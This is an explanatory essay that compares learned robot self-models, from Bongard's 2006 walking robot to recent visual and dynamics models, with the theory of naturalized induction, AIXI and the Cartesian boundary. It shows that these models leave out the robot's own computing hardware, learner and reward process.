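# What Robot Self-Models Leave Out: A Comparison with Naturalized Induction

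## What is a robot self-model, and what is naturalized induction?

A robot self-model is a model a robot uses to predict its own body, usually from its motor commands. Engineers traditionally build these models by hand from design drawings and measurements. A self-modeling robot instead fits the model to its own sensor readings. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, give the usual reasons for doing this: a robot may be hard to model precisely, nobody may know its structure, or its body may change during use.

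Induction here means learning from data what the world is like and what will happen next. Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should do this when the world contains the reasoner and runs the computation that does the reasoning.

A robot with a self-model seems to have made a start on that problem, because its model of the world includes the robot itself. How much of the robot is included depends on how self-models work.

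### Predicting a body

*Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's physical shape and structure, which the robot can acquire at any time without human help. The simplest kind is a kinematic self-model, which computes the positions of the body parts from the joint positions. For an arm with one segment of length $L$, raised to an angle $q$, the tip is at $(L\cos q,\ L\sin q)$. The robot reads $q$ from a sensor in the joint, and it can work out $L$ by moving the arm and measuring where the tip goes. $L$ is then a fitted parameter, and a model of a full robot has many more.

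A mapping from joint positions to body positions involves no forces and no time. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes its humanoid's self-model as geometric rather than physical, and the robot needed outside support while it copied a person's movements. Such a model can still be enough for a crawl: Chen and Tan used one to walk a simulated four-legged robot forward by about 250 millimeters. Predicting what a command will do to a moving body is the job of a dynamics model, which gives the next state for the current state and action. The control literature calls this a forward model, as *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) notes. Nagabandi, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Image-Conditioned Dynamics Models for Control of Under-actuated Legged Millirobots*, write theirs as

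$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, a list of numbers, and $a_t$ is the action, in this case the speeds at which the legs should turn. The neural network $f_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, predicts the change in state. The palm-sized six-legged robot's state has 24 entries: the position, velocity, tilt and rotation of the body, the angles and speeds of the two motor cranks that drive the legs, two electrical readings from the motors, and the battery voltage, included because it affects how the robot runs.

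Fitting the model is a separate step. The robot makes random movements and records what happens after each one. The learner, the computation that fits the model to data, then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. A model fitted this way combines the effects of the body and its surroundings. Slippery ground and a weak motor both reduce how far a command moves the robot, and the formula doesn't identify which part of the prediction is about the robot.

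A third piece, the controller, chooses actions. Nagabandi and colleagues' controller generates random action sequences, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted path with a cost function that penalizes straying from the route. It executes only the first action of the sequence with the lowest penalty, then plans again from fresh measurements. Because each predicted state feeds the next prediction, small errors build up over a long plan. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) counters this by training the model on several steps at a time. Planning with learned dynamics is still in use and still awkward. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) list abrupt jumps in the training data and spurious roughness in the network among the obstacles.

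So there are at least four objects here, and only one of them is the state. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart in their notation. At every time step an update rule $u_\psi$ takes the last $M$ steps of experience and produces new parameters,

$$\theta' = u_\psi(\text{last } M \text{ steps},\ \theta)$$

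and the controller receives $\theta'$ together with a reward function and a planning horizon. The model predicts leg angles. It does not predict $\theta'$, although the learner will produce a new $\theta'$ a moment later and every later prediction depends on it. Nor does it predict what the controller will choose, because the action enters as an input. In these experiments the computation did not even happen on the robot: an external computer did the work and sent leg speeds over radio ten times a second.

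### A robot that carries its own computer

A hypothetical four-legged robot, built from ordinary parts, carries its computer on its back. The robot's state consists of the body's pose and velocity, the leg angles and the battery voltage. The computer runs a learner, which refits $\theta$ to the last second or so of walking, and a controller, which replans fifty times a second, like the one in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021). The controller ranks candidate plans by a score, which is the distance covered along a path less a penalty for leaving it.

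Now the left front leg snaps off. The model predicts four centimeters of forward motion, but the robot moves only three and swings to the left. The learner adjusts $\theta$ until predictions and measurements agree again, and the controller, planning with the new $\theta$, corrects to the right. The loss of the leg is recorded in the parameters, as a changed relation between commands and results, rather than as a "leg missing" entry in the state. Adapting a model in this way is established practice. When Nagabandi and colleagues removed a leg from their real robot, a condition absent from its training, it followed the path clearly better with the adapting model than with a model that did not adapt.

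The fault could instead be in the processor. If it overheats and slows down, plans arrive after thirty milliseconds instead of twenty, and by then the legs have moved. As before, the learner's evidence is a gap between prediction and measurement, and its only remedy is to change $\theta$. It will fit a body with sluggish legs or a floor with poor grip, which may work for a while. But the state has no variable for the processor's temperature or speed, so the model cannot predict that the delay will get worse in the afternoon sun, or that testing fewer candidate plans would cool the chip. If the fault is in the memory that holds $\theta$, the problem is worse, because the faulty hardware also carries out the repair.

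An engineer would suggest adding a temperature sensor, which may fix this fault. The theorists' complaint is more general and concerns reasoners with far more powerful models than this robot has.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a prediction problem that became the standard idealization of learning from data. As Soares (2015) describes it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the universe consists of an agent and an environment. Each turn, the agent receives one bit (0 or 1) from the environment and must predict the next. The environment may be any computer program.

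Solomonoff induction answers by considering every program and giving short ones more weight. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the weight of a string of bits $x$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum is over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. We predict the next bit by comparing the weight of $x$ followed by 1 with the weight of $x$ followed by 0.

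Suppose the data so far are 010101. A program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits these data, and so does one that prints 010101 and then only ones. If the first is 10 bits long and the second is 16, the first has $2^6 = 64$ times the weight of the second, so considering only these two, the odds are 64 to 1 that the next bit is 0. A 1 would rule out the first program and leave the second.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities for any computable source. No computer can carry out the full procedure, though a program can approximate the weights from below. The procedure gives theorists a precise standard against which to compare real learners. The convergence guarantee requires the problem to be realizable, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

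AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. At each step $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for choosing the action:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

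The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting again, now over programs $q$ that turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations and rewards. The bracket adds up the reward from now until the final step $m$. To the left, the alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards and pick the best action at each future step, given what AIXI has received by then. AIXI outputs the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and calculates again.

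Apart from its infinities, AIXI has much the same layout as the walking robot's control loop, and it leaves out the same things. Both have a predictive model that takes actions as input, a planner that searches through that model, and a score. AIXI replaces the robot's single neural network with all possible programs, and its few hundred random plans with an exhaustive search.

### The Cartesian boundary

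Soares describes Solomonoff's problem as one in which a wall separates the agent from its environment, except for a small slit that lets sensory information in. Hutter, who invented AIXI, adds a second slit that lets motor signals out. The Cartesian boundary is this assumption that agent and environment are separate and interact only through fixed inputs and outputs. It is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct things that interact. Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI agent a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it.

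Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, which means she is smaller than her world, is made of the same materials, can reason about and alter herself, and has no clear boundary between her inputs and outputs. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, but every physical machine is in Emmy's position.

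Soares gives a small example, the Heating Up game. An agent can take one prize from a box for a reward of 1. It could also crack the box open and take all ten prizes, but this requires reversing a hash, a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The payoff therefore depends on both what the agent chooses and how its hardware computes that choice. Soares points out that no environment of Hutter's type can represent this game, because such an environment receives only the agent's actions. The walking robot's overheating processor is a more ordinary example of the same problem.

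Even a reasoner as powerful as AIXI cannot get around this by finding itself in the data. AIXI is uncomputable and considers only environments that a program can produce or approach from below, so its hypotheses don't include a world with an AIXI in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that where the environment may contain another AIXI, any analysis that assumes the true environment is among the hypotheses no longer applies. A scaled-down reasoner has a similar problem. Soares imagines one that considers only programs up to a certain length which run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Checking them all takes the reasoner more than $t$ steps per turn, so the world that contains it also runs for more than $t$ steps, and the reasoner gives that world a probability of zero.

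People seem to start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that they have brains and that drugs affect their thinking, so it is fair to ask why a machine with a good general model wouldn't learn the same. A robot with a camera and a mirror could model the box on its back as an object with a position and a temperature. But the Cartesian boundary prevents it from treating damage to the box as a change in its own reasoning. In a Cartesian reasoner's model, anything that happens to the box can only alter the next input.

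### Naturalized induction and bridge hypotheses

Soares asks how an agent embedded in the real world can learn about "the universe which computes it". He wants a problem statement as exact as Solomonoff's, one that specifies which worlds count, how to score a reasoner and how to weight the worlds, and he regards all three as open. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger asks for an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. On either version, a reasoner that models the whole physical world except for the part doing the modeling has not solved the problem.

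Once the reasoner is part of the physical world, it needs a new kind of hypothesis, called a bridge hypothesis, to connect its theory of physics to its data. The theory is about particles or fields, while the data are colors, pixel values or bits, so the theory cannot predict any data without this connection.

Bensinger illustrates it with an imaginary program called Cai, which must continue a sequence of colors (cyan, yellow and magenta):

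CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai starts by assuming that the world is a three-by-three grid in which each tile is black, white or gray and changes according to fixed local laws. Cai is the black tile in the middle and can sense only the four tiles that touch it. A natural guess is that each group of four letters stands for the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order. This guess is one part of a bridge, and the other part is a color code. In Bensinger's Hypothesis A, cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means gray, so the first group, CYYM, stands for a black tile to the south, white tiles to the west and north, and a gray one to the east. Once Cai has decoded the tiles, it can look for laws that explain how they change.

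Hypothesis B fits the same sixteen letters. Its bridge between tiles and colors is more complicated, but its laws for the grid are much simpler. A and B disagree about what the grid looks like now and which colors come next. So the choice of bridge affects the predictions, and the data so far may not be enough to tell which hypothesis is right.

This trade-off fails at both extremes. If bridges can be arbitrarily complex, a reasoner could explain its experiences by supposing that the whole universe is a single apricot, with a separate elaborate link from each atom to some experience. If the bridge must be as simple as possible, the reasoner will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations. A workable method has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against that of the physics, and Bensinger lists finding a sensible way to do this as one of the subproblems.

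Cai's bridge hypotheses so far link its surroundings to its senses. Others link a reasoner's hardware to its computation. A machine that examined its own chips under a microscope would find transistors at positive or negative voltage, but would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Designers could hard-code the answer, but Bensinger objects that they are not certain of it themselves and that a fixed rule will fail when the hardware changes.

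The walking robot does contain some bridges, such as the rule its engineers wrote to turn an encoder's output into a leg angle. Parts of such rules can even adapt. Nagabandi and colleagues report that their learner compensated for errors in the estimate of the robot's pose. But these bridges all connect sensors to the body. The robot has no rule that its plans will come out late when its chip passes ninety degrees, or that its predictions will change if certain memory cells flip. Without such a rule, even a perfect temperature reading would give the robot information only about an object on its back.

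### Three things to look for

The comparison is about what a machine's model covers beyond its body. The substrate is the physical hardware that runs the learner and the controller, including its power, heat and timing. The walking robot's substrate is its processor, memory and the processor's share of the battery. The state includes the battery voltage, but only as something that affects the legs.

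The self-model also leaves out the learning process, which consists of the parameters $\theta$, the rule that updates them, and the controller that acts on the result. To include it, the model would have to predict how $\theta$ will change depending on where the robot walks.

The reward process is the series of physical and computational steps that produce the score. In the robot, a position sensor might feed a few lines of arithmetic that store a number in memory. The model predicts positions, and the controller applies the scoring formula to those predictions. The model does not represent the sensor, the arithmetic or the memory as things that could break or that the robot's actions could alter.

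Naturalized induction requires the reasoner to model all three, because they are parts of the world that computes it. In practice, the robot that lost a leg kept walking without modeling any of them, and a cheap thermal cutoff outside the model might protect the processor well enough. No one has yet shown whether leaving them out harms a machine.

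## What do robot self-models represent, and where does the model stop?

Robot self-models have become much more detailed over twenty years. Early ones were jointed figures in a physics simulator, while some recent ones predict whether any given point in space will be inside the robot's body. A self-model can represent only what its inputs, outputs and space of possible models allow.

### Fifteen candidate bodies

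In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own body plan. It had eight motorized joints, each with a sensor, and two tilt sensors. The engineers fixed the number of limbs at eight but left their arrangement open, so a candidate body could be any flat chain or branching tree. Each candidate was a small physics simulation that took the target angles for the motors and predicted how the main body would tilt.

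The robot learned in a cycle:

1. It performs an action, at first a random one, and records the tilt.
2. A search program generates 15 candidate bodies to fit the readings so far.
3. A second search looks for the action on which the 15 candidates disagree most.
4. The robot performs that action, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Suppose two candidate self-models differ only in the length of one leg. If raising the opposite leg tilts both simulated bodies by five degrees, trying that movement on the real robot won't help choose between them. But if pressing down with the leg whose length is uncertain tilts one body by four degrees and the other by nine, a single trial will favor one of the candidates. After 16 cycles, a third search used the best candidate to look in simulation for movements that carried the body forward. The robot then performed the movements found by that search.

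The general method appeared a year earlier in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005), which also applied it to gene networks and simple abstract machines. It gives high scores to models that fit the results of every test so far, and to tests for which the models predict different results.

The 2006 team tested whether choosing the actions helped by comparing the method with two baselines that used random actions. One baseline took all 16 actions first and then fitted models to the whole batch. The other alternated between acting and fitting, as the robot did. The team ran each method 30 times, with 16 physical actions and about 250,000 internal simulations per run. With chosen actions, 13 of the 30 runs found the correct body plan, against 7 and 8 for the baselines, so choosing actions helped, but most runs still ended with the wrong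 body plan.

The robot does not know its true body plan, so it cannot check its model directly, but it can check whether its 15 candidate models agree with each other. Across the 30 runs, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the model's actual error. The team therefore took the run whose candidates agreed most and used its best model for walking. A correlation of that size makes agreement a useful hint, but all 15 candidates can still agree on a wrong body plan.

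The chosen model was good enough to produce gaits that worked on the real robot. The team ran the gait search on the model 30 times and tried all 30 resulting gaits on the robot. It moved forward fairly consistently with these gaits, but not with random movements. The distances it covered differed somewhat from the predictions. The team attributed the differences between simulated and real gaits mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way.

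Then the team removed the lower part of one leg. The cycle restarted from the best model and estimated the damaged leg's length with an average error of 2.2 centimeters, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the baselines. The robot used the new model to find a different gait and kept moving forward.

This second search was much easier than the first because the program kept the body plan it had inferred before the damage and could only rescale the limbs. It could represent a broken leg as a shorter limb, but it had no way to represent a jammed motor or a loose tilt sensor. For either of those faults, the search would have returned the limb lengths that best reproduced the fault's effects.

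Robots can also recover from damage without modeling themselves. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modeling with control-adaptation, in which a robot searches directly for behavior that works. Self-modeling needs more data but can handle very large changes. Control-adaptation often depends on the damaged robot still resembling a simulation of the undamaged one.

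The candidate bodies include neither the programs that search through them nor the distance score used to choose a gait. Adding the search programs would be hard, partly because the 2005 paper assumes a fixed target. Models and tests that evolve against each other can end up repeating earlier states without improving. Bongard and Lipson argue that their method avoids this because the target system stays fixed, so every new model must fit the old data as well as the new. A leg stays fixed between tests unless it breaks, but a learner that modeled itself would change its own target every cycle, because each cycle rewrites the candidates in its memory.

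### A learned model of an arm

The 2006 robot's engineers wrote the physics by hand, and the robot worked out the structure of its body. Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson later had a neural network learn the physics and the body together. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia University's announcement of the work, describes a four-jointed arm that moved at random through about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the physical arm to within about four centimeters.

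The possible models here are all those the network's weights can express. The engineers therefore didn't have to guess how many limbs to allow, but they gave up some transparency. Bongard and his colleagues had preferred explicit simulations partly because a person can look at one and see whether the body is right, which nobody can do with a list of weights.

Because the training data came from random movement, the model was not tied to any task. The arm used it to pick up objects and drop them in a container, and to write with a marker. When the arm could correct its position between steps, it succeeded at pick-and-place every time. Using the model alone, without feedback, it succeeded 44 percent of the time, so much of the perfect score came from correcting the model's errors along the way.

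The researchers then replaced one part of the arm with a deformed part, which lengthened the arm and changed the angle of the gripper. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed its tasks with little loss of performance. As before, the model covers the arm but none of the computation. Evarts reports that the researchers were next exploring whether robots could also model their "own minds."

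### Models of the body's shape

A model that predicts only where the gripper will be can't say whether the elbow will hit a shelf. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, built one that can answer questions about any point in space. Its inputs are a point $X$ and the joint angles $A$, and its output is the signed distance $d$ from that point to the surface of the robot:

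$$d = F(C(X),\, K(A))$$

$C$, $K$ and $F$ are three parts of one neural network. $C$ processes the point, $K$ processes the joint angles, and $F$ combines the two. A distance of zero means the point is on the robot's surface.

The training data came from five depth cameras, four around the arm and one above it. They captured 7,888 poses of the real arm, taking about eight seconds per pose and more than 17 hours in total. The finished model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace.

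A planner can use the same network in reverse. To touch a ball, it takes points on the ball's surface and adjusts the joint angles until the predicted distance to those points is close to zero. To check for a collision, it does the same calculation with points on an obstacle. In 100 simulated tests with a block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted were safe, and 92 of them were.

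Chen and colleagues also tested damage by unplugging the data cable of one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The robot compared its predicted shape with the camera images and found an unusually large error. It then searched for the joint angles that would best explain the observed shape. One joint's inferred angle was always around 90 degrees, whatever the command, so the program reported a broken motor. In a second test, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. This time the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program classified the error as a change in the body's shape. Training on 50 new examples, which took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, updated the model to match the new shape.

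Those were the only two diagnoses available. Chen and colleagues point out that a motor may stop responding because of a loose cable, overheating or broken hardware, and that these all look the same from outside. In their test, the fault was in the wiring that carries commands to the motor, but the self-model represented it as a fact about a joint. That is enough for planning around the problem, but it would not help a robot work out whether the next command to another motor will get through.

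Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary one. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025. Their network also takes a point in space and the joint angles, but it outputs two numbers: a density $\sigma$, which is above zero where the robot's body is, and a visibility $\alpha$, which says whether the camera can see that point. Adding up the products along a line of sight gives the predicted brightness of one pixel:

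$$\text{pixel} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

The learner compares the predicted silhouette with the real one and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This gives the robot a three-dimensional model from flat images. The team collected 12,000 images, each paired with joint angles, and kept 2,000 of them for testing. When they swapped in a bent link, the predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image, and retraining on new images made the two match again.

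The engineers still supplied a lot. They painted the arms black and blue and filmed them against a plain background so that a simple color rule could separate the robot from the background. They wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model. For collision-free planning, they also gave the robot the position and size of every obstacle in advance, because the self-model doesn't represent the robot's surroundings.

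The self-model also has no variables for the computers involved. Hu and colleagues list a small onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Nano, among the robot's parts, and they report that querying the model for one full image took 0.3 seconds on a desktop machine with a graphics processor. Early in training, the network tended to predict an entirely black image and get stuck there. The engineers handled this from outside, by restarting training when it happened and concentrating on the middle of the picture for the first 200 rounds.

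Robot self-models usually leave out even the condition of the camera. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur and image noise impaired shape prediction, planning and damage recovery in existing visual self-models. They restored performance to nearly its original level by cleaning up the images and separating the robot from cluttered backgrounds before passing them to the model. A model with no variable for the state of the lens can't represent a dirty lens, so this correction has to happen outside the model.

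Robots have come to rely more on cameras anyway, because cameras can replace sensors in the body. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a soft robotic hand with no sensors of its own. Its control system learns from a single camera how the hand responds to commands.

### Finding the right body

The Columbia robots had an easier task in one respect, because nothing else in view was moving. The 29-joint humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* shares the scene with a person or another robot, so it has to identify its own body before modeling it.

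The learner gets two outlines from each camera frame, neither labeled as the robot. The robot's joint readings should match one of the two outlines in the current frame and rarely match an outline from another moment. So the learner trains a network to match each set of joint readings with the frame from the same moment rather than with other frames. The network can do this reliably only by picking the outline that moves with the joints. It picked correctly more than 99 percent of the time, even in simulated scenes where the other body was an identical humanoid. Given the same scenes and joint angles, GPT-5.5 was right 43 percent of the time with a person present and 62 percent with another robot, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

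The robot then learns its shape from the outlines it has picked, so mistakes in the first stage carry over. When the researchers swapped one outline in ten for the other body's, the learned shape gained ghostly extra parts around the other body. When they swapped half, the overlap between the predicted and actual silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

For this robot, the "self" is whichever visible body changes shape in agreement with its joint readings. This test is sensible for finding an arm, but it could never pick out the program that does the matching, because the program has no outline and does not move with the joints.

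### When a good fit hides a wrong model

Visual self-models learn by matching images. Chen and Tan tested whether a good match means that the model is right. Their self-model stores an explicit axis for each joint, separate from its description of how the robot looks, so they could build two models of the same simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes. The axes came from images in one model and from a few measured positions of the end of the arm in the other.

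The two models produced images of almost the same quality, but the image-based model misjudged the position of the end of the arm by 34.2 millimeters on average, compared with 2.5 millimeters for the other model. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score but didn't change the predicted positions.

Checking the plan inside the model was no better. When the controller solved for joint angles that would reach a target, both models predicted that the arm would come within about 0.03 millimeters of it. When the arm carried out the plans, the real errors averaged 2.3 and 7.6 millimeters. On the simulated four-legged robot, the model that did better on this internal check had a foot error nearly ten times as large as the other model's.

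The 2006 robot's agreement score had the same weakness, since it too compared models with each other and with limited data. The remedy in both cases is to measure something outside the model. Chen and Tan could do this because a camera or simulator can show where the end of an arm really is. Checking a model of a learner would require a comparable measurement of the learner.

### When body and surroundings share one state

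The self-models discussed so far describe a robot's body. The surroundings are either missing or, for the 2006 robot, written into a simulator. Dynamics models in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to raise a score, usually don't separate the body from its surroundings.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots*, trained one on several simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The state consists of the position and speed of each motor, the velocity of the body, and its roll and pitch. Their network carries a hidden state $H$, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from one step to the next:

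$$H_0 = \text{corrector}(S_0), \qquad H_t = \text{predictor}(A_t,\, H_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{S}_t = \text{decoder}(H_t)$$

The corrector turns the real starting state $S_0$ into a hidden state. The predictor updates it with each action $A_t$, and the decoder turns the result into a predicted state $\hat{S}_t$. After the first step the model can run on its own predictions. To keep those predictions from drifting, the learner also penalizes errors over sequences of $n = 100$ steps:

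$$L_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mean}\big((\hat{S}_{t+i} - S_{t+i})^2\big)$$

The training data were up to 100,000 random actions, with the states before and after each one. Kwiatkowski and Lipson trained a standard reinforcement learning program entirely inside the model, then tested it in the original simulator. It learned to walk and, without any new data, to jump. A humanoid trained this way on 3,000 recorded steps did as well as one trained directly on a million. The advantage faded with more data, and at 100,000 steps the method they treated as the state of the art did better on three of the four robots they compared. They also found that more complex bodies gained more, a pattern that *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) also reports.

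They call this a self-model, but like the six-legged robot's model, it combines the effects of the body and the floor. The hidden state $H$ could in principle pick up other influences too. For example, if a slow processor left a regular pattern in the data, $H$ might track it, but only as part of how the robot moves.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson also supplied the true reward function, because learning one was beyond the scope of their work. The reward was the body's forward speed for walking and its upward speed for jumping.

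Camera images can mix information about the body and its surroundings even more thoroughly. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a twelve-joint legged robot that learned its dynamics from a single first-person camera, with no prior knowledge of its body. Such a camera mostly records the room, so the robot has to infer its own motion from how the view changes. It can detect a damaged part and adapt because it keeps comparing its predictions with new images.

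Other current work goes the opposite way and keeps body and surroundings in separate records. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, start with a general vision-language model, one trained on images and text, and leave its weights frozen. Around it they build software that stores what the robot has learned about its body. When the robot holds a pen, for example, commands move the gripper but the writing happens at the tip. If the gripper is at position $p$ with orientation $R$, and the tip sits at an offset $r$ from it, then the tip is at

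$$x = p + R\,r$$

and the language model can query this relation instead of guessing it.

The software keeps three stores. The body model holds lasting facts, such as the shape of the fingers and how the view from the wrist camera shifts when the gripper moves. A working memory holds the current scene and temporary facts, such as the grip on a pen. The third store holds rules about what actions achieve. After a failure, the system checks separately whether the requested motion happened, whether the body responded as predicted and whether the intended effect followed, which it could not do with a single shared state. In 32 trials on four real tasks, including writing and pouring, the robot completed 75 percent with the body model and 25 percent when the same language model ran in its ordinary software.

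Lou and colleagues' system also comes closest to keeping track of its own learning. The body model stores the source of each estimate. When an estimate changes, the software finds the rules that relied on it and rechecks them before using them again. So the system represents which parts of its knowledge depend on which others. It does not predict how its estimates will change, and it does not represent the language model that chooses the actions.

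The table below compares what these systems model. "Outside" means the self-model has no variable for the item, even if the engineers handle it elsewhere.

| System | Body | Surroundings | Substrate | Learner | Controller | Reward process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | Limb layout and lengths | Ground, in a hand-written simulator | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside; engineers chose forward distance |
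| Columbia arm, Evarts | Arm's response to commands | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Chen and colleagues | Full shape at any joint angles | Outside; planner receives obstacles | Outside; a cut cable appears as a stuck joint | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hu and colleagues | Full shape at any joint angles | Outside; engineers supply obstacles | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
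| Humanoid, *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence* | Full shape, after finding the right body | Outside; other bodies filtered out | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Chen and Tan | Joint axes and appearance | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Kwiatkowski and Lipson | Joint and body motion | Effects of the floor, mixed with the body's | Outside | Outside | Outside; actions are inputs | Outside; engineers supply the formula |
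| Lou and colleagues | Tool offsets and response to motion | Current scene, in a separate store | Outside | Sources of estimates only | Outside; frozen language model | Outside |

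## Can a robot bring its own computer into the model by adding sensors?

When the walking robot's processor overheated, the learner adjusted its model of the legs, because the state contained nothing about the processor. The natural fix is to add readings to the state from a thermometer on the chip, a meter on its power supply and a timer on its planning. A dynamics model can learn to predict a temperature the same way it learns to predict a leg angle.

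For example, the chip's temperature $T$ might follow

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + h\,n_t - c\,(T_t - T_{\text{air}})$$

where $n_t$ is the number of candidate plans the controller tests in step $t$, $h$ is the warming per plan and $c$ is the rate of cooling. The learner could fit $h$ and $c$ from a few minutes of walking. But $n_t$ is not one of the model's inputs. The action is a list of leg speeds, and the same leg speeds can come from a search through ten plans or ten thousand.

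If the controller always tests the same number, this hardly matters. The warming $h\,n_t$ is then constant, and the model can forecast how hot the chip will get in the afternoon sun. The robot could use the forecast to walk into the shade, but it couldn't cool the chip by planning less. For that, the controller has to be able to vary $n_t$, and the model has to take $n_t$ as an input. The repair therefore requires treating the amount of computing as an action, in addition to adding the thermometer.

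### The Heating Up game with numbers

In Soares's Heating Up game, action $P$ takes a single prize, worth 1, and action $X$ breaks open the box to get all ten, worth 10. An agent that overheats gets nothing.

Soares gives no figures for the heat, so suppose that the agent's excess heat halves every second, that each unit of computing adds one unit of heat, and that the box self-destructs above 10. Cracking the box takes 100 units of computing. An agent that computes at 20 units per second passes the limit in the first second and gets nothing. At 5 units per second, its heat climbs through 5, 7.5 and 8.75 but stays below 10, and after 20 seconds it has the answer and takes all ten prizes. With poorer cooling, the safe speed might be so low that the calculation takes years. Soares likewise says that whether a clever agent can manage $X$ without overheating depends on the environment and hardware.

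Deciding also produces heat. Suppose an agent spends 20 units of thought in one second comparing the two options, concludes that $P$ is safer, and sends $P$. By then the prizes are gone. Another agent sends $P$ after one unit of thought and gets a reward of 1. The game doesn't fit Hutter's framework because the two agents take the same action but get different rewards.

Soares finds another problem in the game. Scoring an agent requires finding it within the world and asking what it "could have done." AIXI can answer that kind of question by running an environment program on each possible sequence of actions. But if the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic world, it will compute exactly one thing, and it is unclear what it means to ask how hot it would have become if it had computed something else. Robot engineers can usually avoid the question by running the robot twice with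 different settings and comparing the results.

### The heat-sensor exchange of 2015

When Soares announced his paper on the forum LessWrong in January 2015, a reader called benjyhirsch objected in the comments that sensors could detect the heat from the computer's hardware and add their readings to the agent's stream of observations. The agent could then learn from experience that certain actions lead to certain readings, and even build an internal causal model in which its own actions heat the computer. If it later took over new cameras and microphones, their data would join the same stream. On this view, an agent can learn its place in the world from observations, as it learns other facts.

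Soares replied by asking how one would measure success. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments:

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

$R_M(A)$ is the total reward agent $A$ collects in environment $M$, and $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits, so simpler environments count for more. Two programs that send the same actions get the same score, even if one runs much hotter. In Soares's terms, the measure has no heat channel from the agent to the environment. Adding a thermometer doesn't create one, because a thermometer carries information from the environment to the agent.

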